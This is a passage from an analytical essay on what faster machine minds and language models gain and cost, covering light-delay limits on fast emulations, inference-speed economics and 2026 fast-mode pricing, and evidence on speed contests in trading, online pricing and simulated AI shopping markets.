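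None of this proves that copies must fail. Most theorists believe that P-complete problems are inherently serial, but no one has proved it for any of them. Liu and colleagues also stress that their results concern the hardest cases, and that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give an answer close enough to use. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) separates these possibilities. On some inherently serial tasks, a shallow circuit can be right on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. On "average-case serial" tasks it must fail on at least some fixed fraction, and on "maximally serial" tasks it does no better than guessing. Copies can replace speed for most purposes on the first kind of task and for none on the last, but an employer can't tell from theory alone which kind a job contains.

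Tests of language models suggest that serial work is common in practice. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which models answered math questions using a fixed total amount of text, and one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that writing out intermediate steps helped models on P-complete tasks but not on highly parallel ones. It also cites a finding that the success rate of Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain.

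These experiments show the value of long chains of thought, which differs slightly from the value of speed. A mind at human speed can follow the same chain as a fast one and reach the same answer later. So an owner gains from buying speed for a serial task only if the answer is worth more when it comes sooner.

### Henson's 300-metre community

Signals take time to cross a distance, and the faster a mind runs, the longer that delay seems to it. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson assumed that people can converse comfortably if a signal's round trip takes no more than two seconds. At s = 1,000,000, two subjective seconds last two millionths of a second. Light travels 600 metres in that time, so the other party can be at most 300 metres away.

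Henson pictured a community of such minds as a sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean for cooling. Each mind fills a 10-centimetre cube, and the cubes cover the surface in a single layer. The surface is about 283,000 square metres, so at 100 cubes per square metre it holds 28 million minds. He gave each one 20 kilowatts and put the total at 540 gigawatts, though his figures multiply to about 565.

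Henson's figure of 20 kilowatts per mind depends on hardware a thousand times as efficient as the brain. Current chips need about 10 gigawatts to run a mind at this speed, so his whole supply would run about 56 minds. His figure is still not physically absurd. If a mind needs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, 20 kilowatts gives each operation about 700 times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

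Each tenfold speed-up shrinks the sphere's diameter tenfold and its surface a hundredfold. On Henson's figures, 2.8 billion minds could live together at s = 100,000, but only 280,000 at ten million and 2,800 at a hundred million. He called the result a "physics-enforced oligarchy". The population falls a hundredfold each time because he assumes a single layer of cubes. The pipe-cooled cities that Hanson expects would come closer to filling the whole volume. If minds did fill it, the population would start much higher and fall a thousandfold with each tenfold speed-up.

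The 300 metres is also generous. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, according to Sandberg, which reduces the distance to 210 metres and halves the population. Hanson's stricter standard for a good meeting is a delay shorter than a person's reaction time. He concludes that minds at s = 1,000 need to be within 15 kilometres of each other, which makes a signal's round trip a tenth of a subjective second. At s = 1,000,000 the same standard allows 15 metres, and Henson's sphere would hold about 71,000 minds.

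Distance limits the size of a single mind as well. If a brain takes 200 steps a second, a mind at s = 1,000,000 has five billionths of a second for each step, and light travels 1.5 metres in that time. Any parts that must exchange signals at every step have to fit within that distance. Under the assumptions that give 10 gigawatts, the mind needs about ten million of today's AI chips, which cannot fit into a space that small at any price.

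### Henson's delays, corrected

Henson also worked out how long a mind at s = 1,000,000 would wait for a reply from farther away. Three of his four figures are wrong. The table assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light and follow the Earth's surface to reach its far side.

| Round trip to | Calendar time | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 | Henson's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 1.5 days | 3 days |
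| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days | 2 months |
| Far side of Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years | 2,169 years |
| Spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 years | 20,000 years | 20 million years | 20 million years |

He correctly gave two fifteenths of a second for light to go once around the planet. A round trip to the far side takes the same time, but he seems to have doubled it. His figure for the Moon is also about double, and his figure for Earth's orbit is 34 times too long. The numbers were the same when he reposted the essay to a mailing list in January 2024. Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*, praised the essay without questioning them, but correctly said that a text message would take hours to cross the world.

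The corrections matter most for Henson's larger conclusion, that a communicating civilisation would have to be much smaller than the Earth. He thought 2,000 years was too long for a political community to wait for an answer. It probably is, but 63 years is within a lifetime, and a day and a half is less time than most letters take. In the blog post *Henson On Ems*, Hanson replied that cultures have held together when messages took weeks, and that people today have many cultures even though they can all talk almost instantly. He added that commuting time has done more than talking distance to set the size of cities. He accepted that ems might organise in some way at the scale where talking is easy, but expected important dealings at larger scales too.

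Easy conversation is still valuable, and faster minds can have it with fewer others. A mind at s = 1,000 can meet people throughout a large city even by Hanson's strict standard, while one at s = 1,000,000 can meet only those in one building. Hanson expects minds to slow down as their cities grow.

### Slowing down, moving closer or working on something else

A fast mind can slow down to talk. Suppose a mind that normally runs at s = 1,000,000 drops to s = 1,000 to chat with someone 300 kilometres away, and the chat lasts ten minutes as the slowed mind experiences it. That takes 0.6 seconds of calendar time, during which the mind could have done a week of thinking at its normal speed. This is a serious loss if a rival keeps working. The mind could instead send a slowed-down copy and keep working itself, but it would then have to wait for the copy's report.

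A mind can also move closer to the person it wants to talk to. Henson suggested a "core swap", in which the mind transfers to an empty machine near that person, and he thought a community might keep a tenth of its machines free for this. If a mind's state fills 10¹⁴ bytes and the link carries 10¹² bytes a second, the transfer takes 100 seconds, which is 28 subjective hours at s = 1,000 and more than three subjective years at s = 1,000,000. Moving also brings the mind closer to some people and farther from others, so it does not extend the distance over which the mind can talk at any one time.

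A reader of Henson's essay proposed a third answer. Magellan's backers did not sit idle for the three years his ships were away, and a mind at s = 1,000 could likewise manage a thousand times as many projects. This would keep the mind busy, but each project would take as long as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that wait for human decisions, citing Gustafson's law that extra capacity may be better used to do more work in the same time than to do the same work faster. A thousand slower copies could also run a thousand projects, at about the same cost. The single fast mind has an advantage only when the projects need close coordination, since it can keep track of all of them itself.

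A forecast has therefore ignored these limits if the mind it describes would spend much of its time waiting. By Amdahl's formula, a mind that works on one task at a time waits more than half the time once its speed-up, s, exceeds (1 − b)/b, where b is the share of the work that stays slow. If that share is 10 per cent, this happens above s = 9. For the mind to stay busy at least half the time at s = 1,000, the slow part of its work must be no more than a person would do in two hours of a 2,000-hour working year. At s = 1,000,000, the limit falls to seven seconds.

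An analyst can check a forecast in Henson's essay this way. He cites Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, on the possibility of doing a million years of science and engineering in one year. Even with infinitely fast thought, that requires the slow share to be below one part in a million, or about a seventh of a second in a 40-hour week. If the minds instead had to wait one calendar day for each experiment, they would go about 2,700 subjective years between results. The forecaster would have to explain what the minds did while they waited, and why anyone would pay to run them that fast.

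## What extra speed costs in language models now

No one has built an emulation, so estimates of what a faster one would cost rest on engineering arguments, but language models already have prices. Since February 2026 Anthropic has sold the same model at two speeds, and several companies now run models on chips designed for faster answers. Language models are relevant here whether or not they count as digital minds, because they do work that people would otherwise have to think through, in steps that must come in order, and customers can pay to have those steps done faster.

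### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the chip makes a pass through the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes in a row. Reading a question is quicker because all its tokens are there from the start, so the chip can process them together.

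Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how fast these passes can go. Erdil, a researcher at the organisation Epoch AI, began with a model small enough for one chip. In each pass the chip must fetch the weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the time:

time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of weights, p is the number of bytes per weight, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C is the number of operations the chip performs per second. The batch size, b, is the number of requests processed together in one pass.

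Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each. An H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read all the weights, which allows 206 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one request takes only 16 microseconds per token, so the chip can serve about 300 requests in the same pass before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each request still gets 206 tokens a second. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost $2.70 with one request and just under a cent with 300.

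Real services fall well short of these ideal figures, but serving requests together still saves a lot. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6.

### Why more chips stop helping

To go faster than this, the owner has to split the weights among several chips so that each has less to fetch. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes time however little data it carries. In a simplified version of his model, Erdil gives the time per token on n chips as

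time per token = 2Lrt(√n − 1) + pN/(nB)

where L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time a message takes to get from one chip to the next. Adding chips shrinks the second term and increases the first. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, and Erdil takes t to be one microsecond. With 16-bit weights, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Fetching weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second | Cost per token, relative to the minimum |
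|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 15 |

The model is fastest on 26 chips, and each extra chip of the same kind slows it down. Erdil notes that without the delays from exchanging data between chips, the owner could quadruple the speed each time the cost per token doubled, indefinitely.

The simplified formula also underestimates the cost of speed, because it leaves out the limit on how much data the links between chips can carry. Larger batches put more data in every exchange, so a fast service has to use small batches, and each customer pays for a bigger share of the chips. Erdil's full model includes this limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives a maximum of 122 tokens a second at any price, and a sensible commercial speed of 61 tokens a second at $1.31 per million tokens. For all five models he examined,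 the maximum was between 1.5 and 2 times the commercial speed.

Epoch AI's short summary of *Inference economics of language models* gives two rules of thumb. Speed falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so chips from the start-up Groq, which have up to 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, would be up to about 2.9 times as fast. Erdil found that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

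Speculative decoding reduces the number of sequential passes a large model needs to produce a text. A small, quick model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If each guess has an 80 per cent chance of being accepted, four guesses yield about three tokens per pass on average, and adding more guesses cannot raise the average above five. Erdil estimates that this technique roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token.

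Delays between chips could also keep emulations far below the million-fold top cheap speed that Hanson estimates. Erdil puts the fixed delay of one exchange at 6.8 microseconds with Nvidia's standard software. If an emulation takes 200 steps per subjective second and its chips must make one such exchange per step, it can't run faster than about s = 735. Hardware designed for emulations could certainly do better, but its designers would have to give the links between chips as much attention as the chips themselves.

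### How much buyers value speed

Erdil also tried to infer what speed is worth to customers. He assumed that a token's value grows as vᵅ, where v is the number of tokens per second, and that customers choose the speed with the highest ratio of value to price. At that speed, a 1 per cent increase in speed raises the price per token by α per cent. To match the speeds and prices on sale in 2024, he needed an α of about 3, though he used 4 for some of his results.

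Taken literally, an α of 3 means that a token is worth eight times as much if it arrives in half the time. This seems too high for most uses. The method treats all customers alike, and any error in the cost model leads to an error in α. The method also predicts more demand for speed than sellers have found since.

### Fast-mode prices in 2026

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model on 7 February 2026. According to Willison's *Claude* (2026), it offered up to 2.5 times the normal speed at six times the normal price per token, with a 50% discount until 16 February. The reseller Vercel says in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* that a later model's fast mode gives each request more computing power without changing the quality of the answers.

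Anthropic charged the same fast-mode price for Opus 4.7, then cut it by two thirds for Opus 4.8. Based on the standard prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, the cut took fast mode from six times the standard price to twice the standard price. The ratio has stayed at two through Claude Fable 5.2, whose prices Anthropic published on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

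These offers can be compared by an exponent:

e = ln(price ratio) / ln(speed ratio)

If e is 0, fast and slow tokens cost the same. If e is 1, doubling the speed doubles the price of each token. The table's figures assume the advertised speed ratio of 2.5 is accurate.

| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Price ratio | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, launch discount | $25 | $75 | 3 | 1.20 |
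| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 1.96 |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | $25 | $50 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | 0.76 |

At the faster speed, a customer who keeps the model busy gets 2.5 times as much output per hour. The hourly bill was 15 times as high at the original price and is now five times as high.

None of these exponents measures cost. The advertised speed stayed the same while the price ratio fell from six to two, so either fast service became much cheaper to provide within months or the first price included a large profit. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, believed that fast Opus 4.6 had the highest profit margin of any Anthropic product. The cost ratio could now be above or below two, because the standard price also includes an unknown margin.

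Customers also did not always get the advertised speed. SemiAnalysis reported that standard Opus 4.6 produced about 40 tokens a second, while the fast version produced over 100 at first and about 70 later. The later speed was 1.75 times the standard speed for six times the price, which gives an e of 3.2.

Prices for openly available models suggest a smaller premium for speed, perhaps because any company with the hardware can serve them. According to Willison, the Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K2 model in August 2025 at four times the speed for twice the standard price, and planned to raise that to four times the standard price in September. Those offers give exponents of 0.5 and 1 for price relative to speed. The software developer Alderson found providers running another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens a second. One provider offered 109 tokens a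 second for not much more than the cheapest provider charged.

Customers' response to fast mode is evidence against a uniform α of 3. At that α, a token that arrived 2.5 times as fast would be worth nearly 16 times as much, and everyone would have bought fast mode even at six times the price. Alderson, who called the prices "eye watering", had met nobody who used such variants for everyday work. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Much of the premium therefore seems to come from people who do not want to wait. Wanting to beat a rival is a different motive, and experiments with fast and slow agents in markets test it more directly.

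### Chips built for speed

Specialised chips can run language models much faster than fast mode does. Cerebras, an American company, makes each of its chips from almost an entire silicon wafer. Willison describes one as 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Data that would have to travel between H100s can stay on one chip, which avoids much of the delay in Erdil's formula.

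OpenAI released its first model for these chips in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of the company's coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* (2026) puts the speedup at about 15 times. Within ten days OpenAI had raised the speed to over 1,200 tokens a second.

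Larger models followed. VentureBeat (2026) reported an independent measurement of 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which used graphics chips, and 23 times the median. In August, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which would make the standard speed about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) said that only selected customers would have access at first.

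Small models can run much faster still. The Canadian start-up Taalas built a chip for a single model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and reached 17,000 tokens a second. It did so by storing the weights at very low precision and giving up the ability to run any other model. A single-model chip would be a costly commitment for a company that expects to replace its best model within a few months.

These results weaken any conclusion that rests only on Erdil's speed limits, because those limits apply to H100s, not to language models in general. New hardware raised the limit roughly tenfold in about a year. The cost of providing this extra speed is hard to infer from prices, because a chip maker with a new product may charge less than its costs to win customers, or far more while supply is short.

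### What an agent gains

An AI agent spends part of its time waiting for programs and file searches, and a faster model does not shorten that wait. Alderson gives rough figures for one turn of a coding agent at 50 tokens a second and estimates the effect of running the model at 250. The last two columns use the same figures for fast mode and for a model 14 times as fast.

| | 50 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s | Fast mode (2.5×) | 14× |
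|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model generates text | 40 s | 8 s | 16 s | 3 s |
| Tools run | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Person reviews | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Whole turn | 65 s | 33 s | 41 s | 28 s |
| Speed-up of the turn | – | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

By Amdahl's law, the 25 seconds of tools and review limit the speed-up of the whole turn to a factor of 2.6. They also raise the price of extra speed on a finished turn, which is what the customer wants. Fast mode now doubles the price of a token and makes this turn 1.6 times as fast, so the exponent for the whole turn is 1.5, about twice the exponent for tokens. At the launch price, the exponent for the turn was 3.9.

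The gain is also slightly smaller than the table suggests. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the setting speeds up output tokens but is not meant to shorten the wait before the first one. An agent that calls tools many times repeats that wait after each call.

If no person reviews the work, a model five times as fast cuts the turn from 55 seconds to 23, making it 2.4 times as fast. Tools take up most of those 23 seconds. Developers can speed up the tools too, but Alderson thinks this is becoming harder for people who run tools on their own computers, because demand from AI has raised hardware prices. He expects demand for faster models to level off for many agents, with exceptions such as mathematical research, where a model may reason for a long time without calling a tool.

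### Thinking fast or thinking well

In 2024, users of the online forum LessWrong debated at length whether buyers would want much faster machine thought. The exchange began when the AI researcher Matthew Barnett remarked on the chance of an AI takeover within 50 years. Another commenter objected that 50 calendar years might hold several thousand years' worth of history once AI systems were thinking at high speed. Barnett replied that, as he recalled, wars had not become more frequent as economies grew, so calendar time might be the better measure. The commenter answered that economic growth had never made anyone think ten times faster, and expected AI to make thought roughly a thousand times faster.

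Barnett doubted that subjective speed mattered much in itself. He imagined a society whose members think 100 times as fast as we do but make one decision every 100 years, and thought it would have fewer wars than ours. He also doubted that AI systems would think very fast. GPT-4 produced fewer tokens per second than GPT-3.5, but people often preferred it because it gave better answers. He saw a trade-off between thinking fast and thinking well, and no general reason for buyers to choose speed.

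The commenter thought this reasoning would fail once AI had transformed the economy, because an economy that doubles in weeks has to design and build things extremely quickly. AI systems would also reach fairly good judgements very fast, and since further reasoning brings diminishing returns, they would settle most decisions sooner. Barnett asked for a prediction that could be tested earlier. The commenter predicted that in various applications people would considerably prefer faster models, including ones much faster than humans, and that in many applications they would put speed ahead of quality.

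Barnett agreed about simple work such as arithmetic, where computers are already far faster than people, but disagreed about complex work such as running a company. He guessed that for the decisions that matter most to the economy, buyers would put quality first and settle on response times within a factor of 10 to 100 of a person's. Some very important tasks might even take an AI longer than a person. He called these guesses speculative.

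The commenter's short-term prediction has come true. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell speed as a separate product, and some experienced users have given up quality to get it. SemiAnalysis said it had chosen faster tokens over the most intelligent model for the first time, and at a considerably higher price. Alderson switched from Claude Fable back to Opus largely because Fable was slow. He says this was possible only because models had become good enough for most of his work. When few models were good enough, redoing a faster model's mistakes soon used up the time it had saved. Buyers like Alderson want quality up to some threshold and speed after that, which fits the commenter's point about diminishing returns. The threshold is presumably higher for running a company than for most programming.

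Barnett was right that the best models would not become much faster by default. Erdil estimated 61 tokens a second for GPT-4 at a sensible price, and in 2026 the standard versions of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at about 40 and 54 tokens a second. The square-root rule helps explain this, since making a model larger to improve its answers also makes it slower.

Barnett's guess about human latency is harder to test because the result depends on which human activity is used for comparison. Epoch AI gives 10 tokens a second as the old benchmark of human reading speed. By that standard, Opus 4.6 ran at four times human speed and GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 75 times in its fastest mode, both within his range. But people write much more slowly than they read, so the fastest mode would be well outside his range if compared with human writing.

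Finished tasks are a better test of speed than tokens. Anthropic reported that its newest models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. If the models were 100 times faster than people, the top of Barnett's range, people would need 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. They would very probably need longer, which is evidence against his guess. The evidence is weaker if many copies of the model shared the work, because part of the gain would then come from the number of copies instead of their speed.

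Neither side of the dispute gave much attention to the long chains of reasoning that models now write. This reasoning improves their answers, so there is no longer a direct trade-off between speed and quality for a given model. In ten minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 32,000 tokens at its standard speed and 450,000 at its fastest, so a customer with a deadline can pay for speed to get more reasoning. Epoch AI cites long reasoning as a reason human reading speed is no longer a useful benchmark.

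Customers who use extra speed this way may wait as long as before and get a better answer, as Barnett would expect. Others will take the same answer sooner. According to tbreak, Cerebras ran 2,500 expert-level questions through GPT-5.6 Sol in its fastest mode in a little over 11 hours, or about 16 seconds a question. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours, or about 113 seconds a question, to reach similar accuracy. Customers would seem to gain little from the longer wait on questions like these. The choice between a better answer and a quicker one depends on how soon further reasoning stops improving the result. There is still very little evidence about when that happens for decisions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether to buy a rival company.

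## How to measure what speed wins in markets

Customers who pay for a faster language model mostly want to avoid waiting. The argument from competition applies only to buyers who lose business whenever a rival is quicker. How common those buyers would be depends on whether sellers in each market earn money by being first, doing more work per day, or doing better work, since only markets that reward being first are speed contests.

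### A test for speed contests

An analyst can sort markets by imagining a change in speed and working out who would lose by it.

| Change | Market pays for being first | Market pays for doing more | Market pays for doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller replaces a mind at s = 1,000 with 1,000 copies at human speed | It loses most prizes, unless the copies can share each job | Its income stays the same | Its income stays about the same |
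| One seller takes twice as long over each job | It loses most prizes | Its income halves | Its income rises if the work improves |
| Every seller runs at half speed | The same sellers win the same prizes | Customers get half as much work | Customers get the same work later |

A translation agency mostly sells volume, so a thousand copies at human speed serve it as well as one fast mind. An architect whose clients compare finished designs can earn more by taking longer. Software companies that pay for reports of security flaws often pay only the first person to report each one. This rewards finding flaws quickly, but it may not favour fast minds, because a thousand copies can search a thousand parts of a program at once.

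The last row of the table distinguishes a contest from ordinary impatience. A storm warning is worth less if it comes late, even with only one forecaster, so customers would lose out if all forecasters slowed down. In a pure contest, nobody would lose anything that matters if every seller ran at half speed, and the sellers would save half their hardware bill. Most markets mix all three kinds of reward, so the useful measure is how much of the sellers' income depends on finishing first.

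### Races on stock exchanges

The best-measured speed contest is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. On a stock exchange, some traders post prices at which they will trade. When news changes what a share is worth, the posted prices are briefly out of date. Other traders rush to trade at the old price while the trader who posted it rushes to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so someone wins even if everybody saw the news at the same moment. Economists call profiting from these outdated prices latency arbitrage.

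In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two assets tied to the S&P 500 share index, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades near New York. Their prices should move together, but over milliseconds they don't, so a trader who sees one move can buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the profit from each stayed constant. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to cover the distance, so by 2011 traders had little time left to save.

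This is how a speed contest should behave, but the evidence comes from only one pair of assets. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured races on the London Stock Exchange in the shares of the 350 largest UK companies, over 43 trading days in 2015. Standard market data leave out failed attempts, so researchers could not see who had lost a race, or even that there had been one. The study instead used every message between traders and the exchange about those shares, some 2.2 billion in all. It counted a race when at least two traders went for the same shares at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The attempts also had to be so close together that the second trader could not have been reacting to the first.

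| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each of the 100 largest shares | 537, or about one a minute |
| Winner's lead over the first loser | Most often 5–10 microseconds; median 46, mean 79 |
| Share of trading volume in those 100 shares | 22% |
| Races won by the top three firms | About 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Average prize | About £2 |
| Total prizes per year, UK | About £60 million |
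| Total prizes per year, share markets worldwide | About $5 billion |

The worldwide figure is extrapolated from London. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how far apart in time two messages can be and still count as a race. The concentration of winners is more certain, because the researchers could see which firm sent each message. The top six firms also accounted for 87 per cent of the losses, so they were mostly racing one another. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers meant the other was processed first.

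A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so a mind at s = 1,000 would take about 200 microseconds, over four times the median gap between winner and loser in these races. A circuit following a simple rule would easily beat it. So although high-frequency trading shows how sellers behave in a speed contest, it gives little direct reason to run a mind fast. The minds would be more useful for designing the circuits, where an extra day of thought may be worth more than reacting a microsecond sooner.

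### What the fastest trading firm earns

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a firm's profit depends on its speed or on how its speed ranks against other firms'. It examines 16 high-frequency trading firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. It measures a firm's reaction time by how soon the firm placed an order of its own after another trader accepted one of its posted prices.

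Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day from trading these shares. Being in the top five added about 15,500, and being the fastest added a further 24,600, for a total of about 51,000, nearly five times what the slower firms earned. Once the analysis included a firm's rank, its absolute reaction time no longer predicted its revenue. The leader earned more because it got to more opportunities before anyone else, and it did not earn reliably more per krona traded.

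Faster firms might have earned more because they had better staff. To check this, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered traders a quicker connection. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue grew more at the firms that moved up. This supports the idea that rank itself causes the profit, though seven firms are too few to settle it.

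Most firms didn't try to be the fastest. The leader's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, while the average across all firms stayed near 25 milliseconds. Slower firms can make money in other ways, perhaps by making better use of news or by holding shares longer. But new entrants tended to be slow, earned less and were more likely to leave.

So the leader kept its advantage but did not drive every slower firm out of the market in five years. The replicator equation predicts that fast types will end up with nearly everything if their resources keep growing faster than those of slower types. A trading firm can't easily keep growing that way, because its winnings don't create more out-of-date prices to exploit. It would have to invest its winnings in something else, where its speed might not help.

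Three large trading firms whose accounts Baron and colleagues examined kept a substantial profit even after paying to compete on speed. Their fixed costs, which include equipment and data, were between 18 and 27 per cent of their trading revenue in 2014, and they also paid fees on every trade.

The last few microseconds are worth almost nothing to everyone else, because the price would have corrected a moment later anyway. The winner's gain is a loss to whoever posted the old price. In the London data, firms outside the top six had posted 58 per cent of the volume that traded in races. Traders who expect such losses offer worse prices to everybody. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. Budish and colleagues propose eliminating them by having exchanges process orders in batches.

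Aquilina and colleagues accept that replacing human traders with computers made trading cheaper, but say most of the fall in costs seems to have come by the mid-2000s. After that, further increases in speed mostly changed who made the profit. This fits the weak conclusion, that competitors will run faster than humans, better than it fits any claim that society gains from each further increase.

### Shops that change their prices at different speeds

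Few businesses work like a stock exchange, so ordinary trade is a better guide to most of a digital economy. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 per cent more.

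Other differences between the shops may explain part of this gap, since a shop with low costs may also have better software. But Brown and MacKay show that a difference in speed is enough to produce it. In a simple example, two shops have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 10 minus its own price in pounds plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same moment, each does best at £10, sells 10 units and makes £100.

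Now suppose one shop sets its price on Sunday and the other responds within the hour. The slow shop knows its rival will follow any price cut, so a cut would win few customers. Its best price rises to £15. The fast shop undercuts it at £12.50, sells 12.5 units and makes £156.25, while the slow shop sells 7.5 units and makes £112.50. Both shops earn more than before. Their customers buy the same 20 units but pay £268.75 instead of £200.

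The fast shop earns more than the slow one, but the slow one still does better by staying slow than by matching its rival's speed, if matching would take both of them back to £10. Brown and MacKay find that when firms can choose how often to change their prices, each has a reason to be either faster or slower than its rival, so they settle at different speeds. This is an important exception to the idea that competition makes everyone speed up.

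The effect on real customers is smaller than in this example, where nobody stops buying when prices rise. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the five retailers and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, and reduced consumers' benefit from buying by 4 per cent. They also found that if every firm used software that responded automatically to rivals' prices, prices could reach cartel levels without any agreement between the firms.

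The faster seller has even more power in a later theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025). There, one firm reacts quickly to its rival's price and also commits to a lasting rule for how it will react. It can then push prices above the competitive level on its own, and can earn more than it would in a cartel. Speed alone is not enough, because the rival must also believe that the rule will stay in force. A fast mind that can change its plans at any moment may be harder to believe on this point than a simple program.

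### Buying agents that take the first offer

AI buyers can create a speed contest where human buyers might not. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants and building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. The buying agents searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid.

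Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, but the ratio was 4.5 in the least biased case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose contractors and took the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. The leading models showed little bias towards businesses at the top of the search results, so they were not simply picking whatever came first in a list.

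Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses facing buyers that take the first offer would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. Taking the first offer harms customers only if a later one is better. The buyers seem to have chosen badly when they had more choice. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early offers from unsuitable businesses were part of the reason.

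This contest looks easier to end than the one on stock exchanges. A trader cannot change the order in which an exchange handles messages, but a customer can tell a buying agent to collect five offers before choosing, and customers who lose money through haste have a reason to give that instruction. The bias may also not persist, since the simulated buyers had no chance to learn from bad purchases and much newer models are now on sale. Even if it did, a business could reply first by sending a standard offer, which takes very little thought.

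### When a quick answer beats a good one

The value of speed also depends on how much quality a seller gives up to get it. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5 language models in simulated share trading and the video game *Street Fighter*. They made each model faster by storing some of its weights less precisely, which also made its answers worse.

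The trading test used one day's prices for Nvidia and Amazon shares, and gave better prices to agents that responded sooner.

| Model size, billions of weights | Time per decision | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,302 ms | 17.2% |
| 14 | 801 ms | 23.1% |
| 14 | 713 ms | 26.5% |
| 14 | 623 ms | 12.9% |
| 7 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| 7 | 386 ms | −7.3% |

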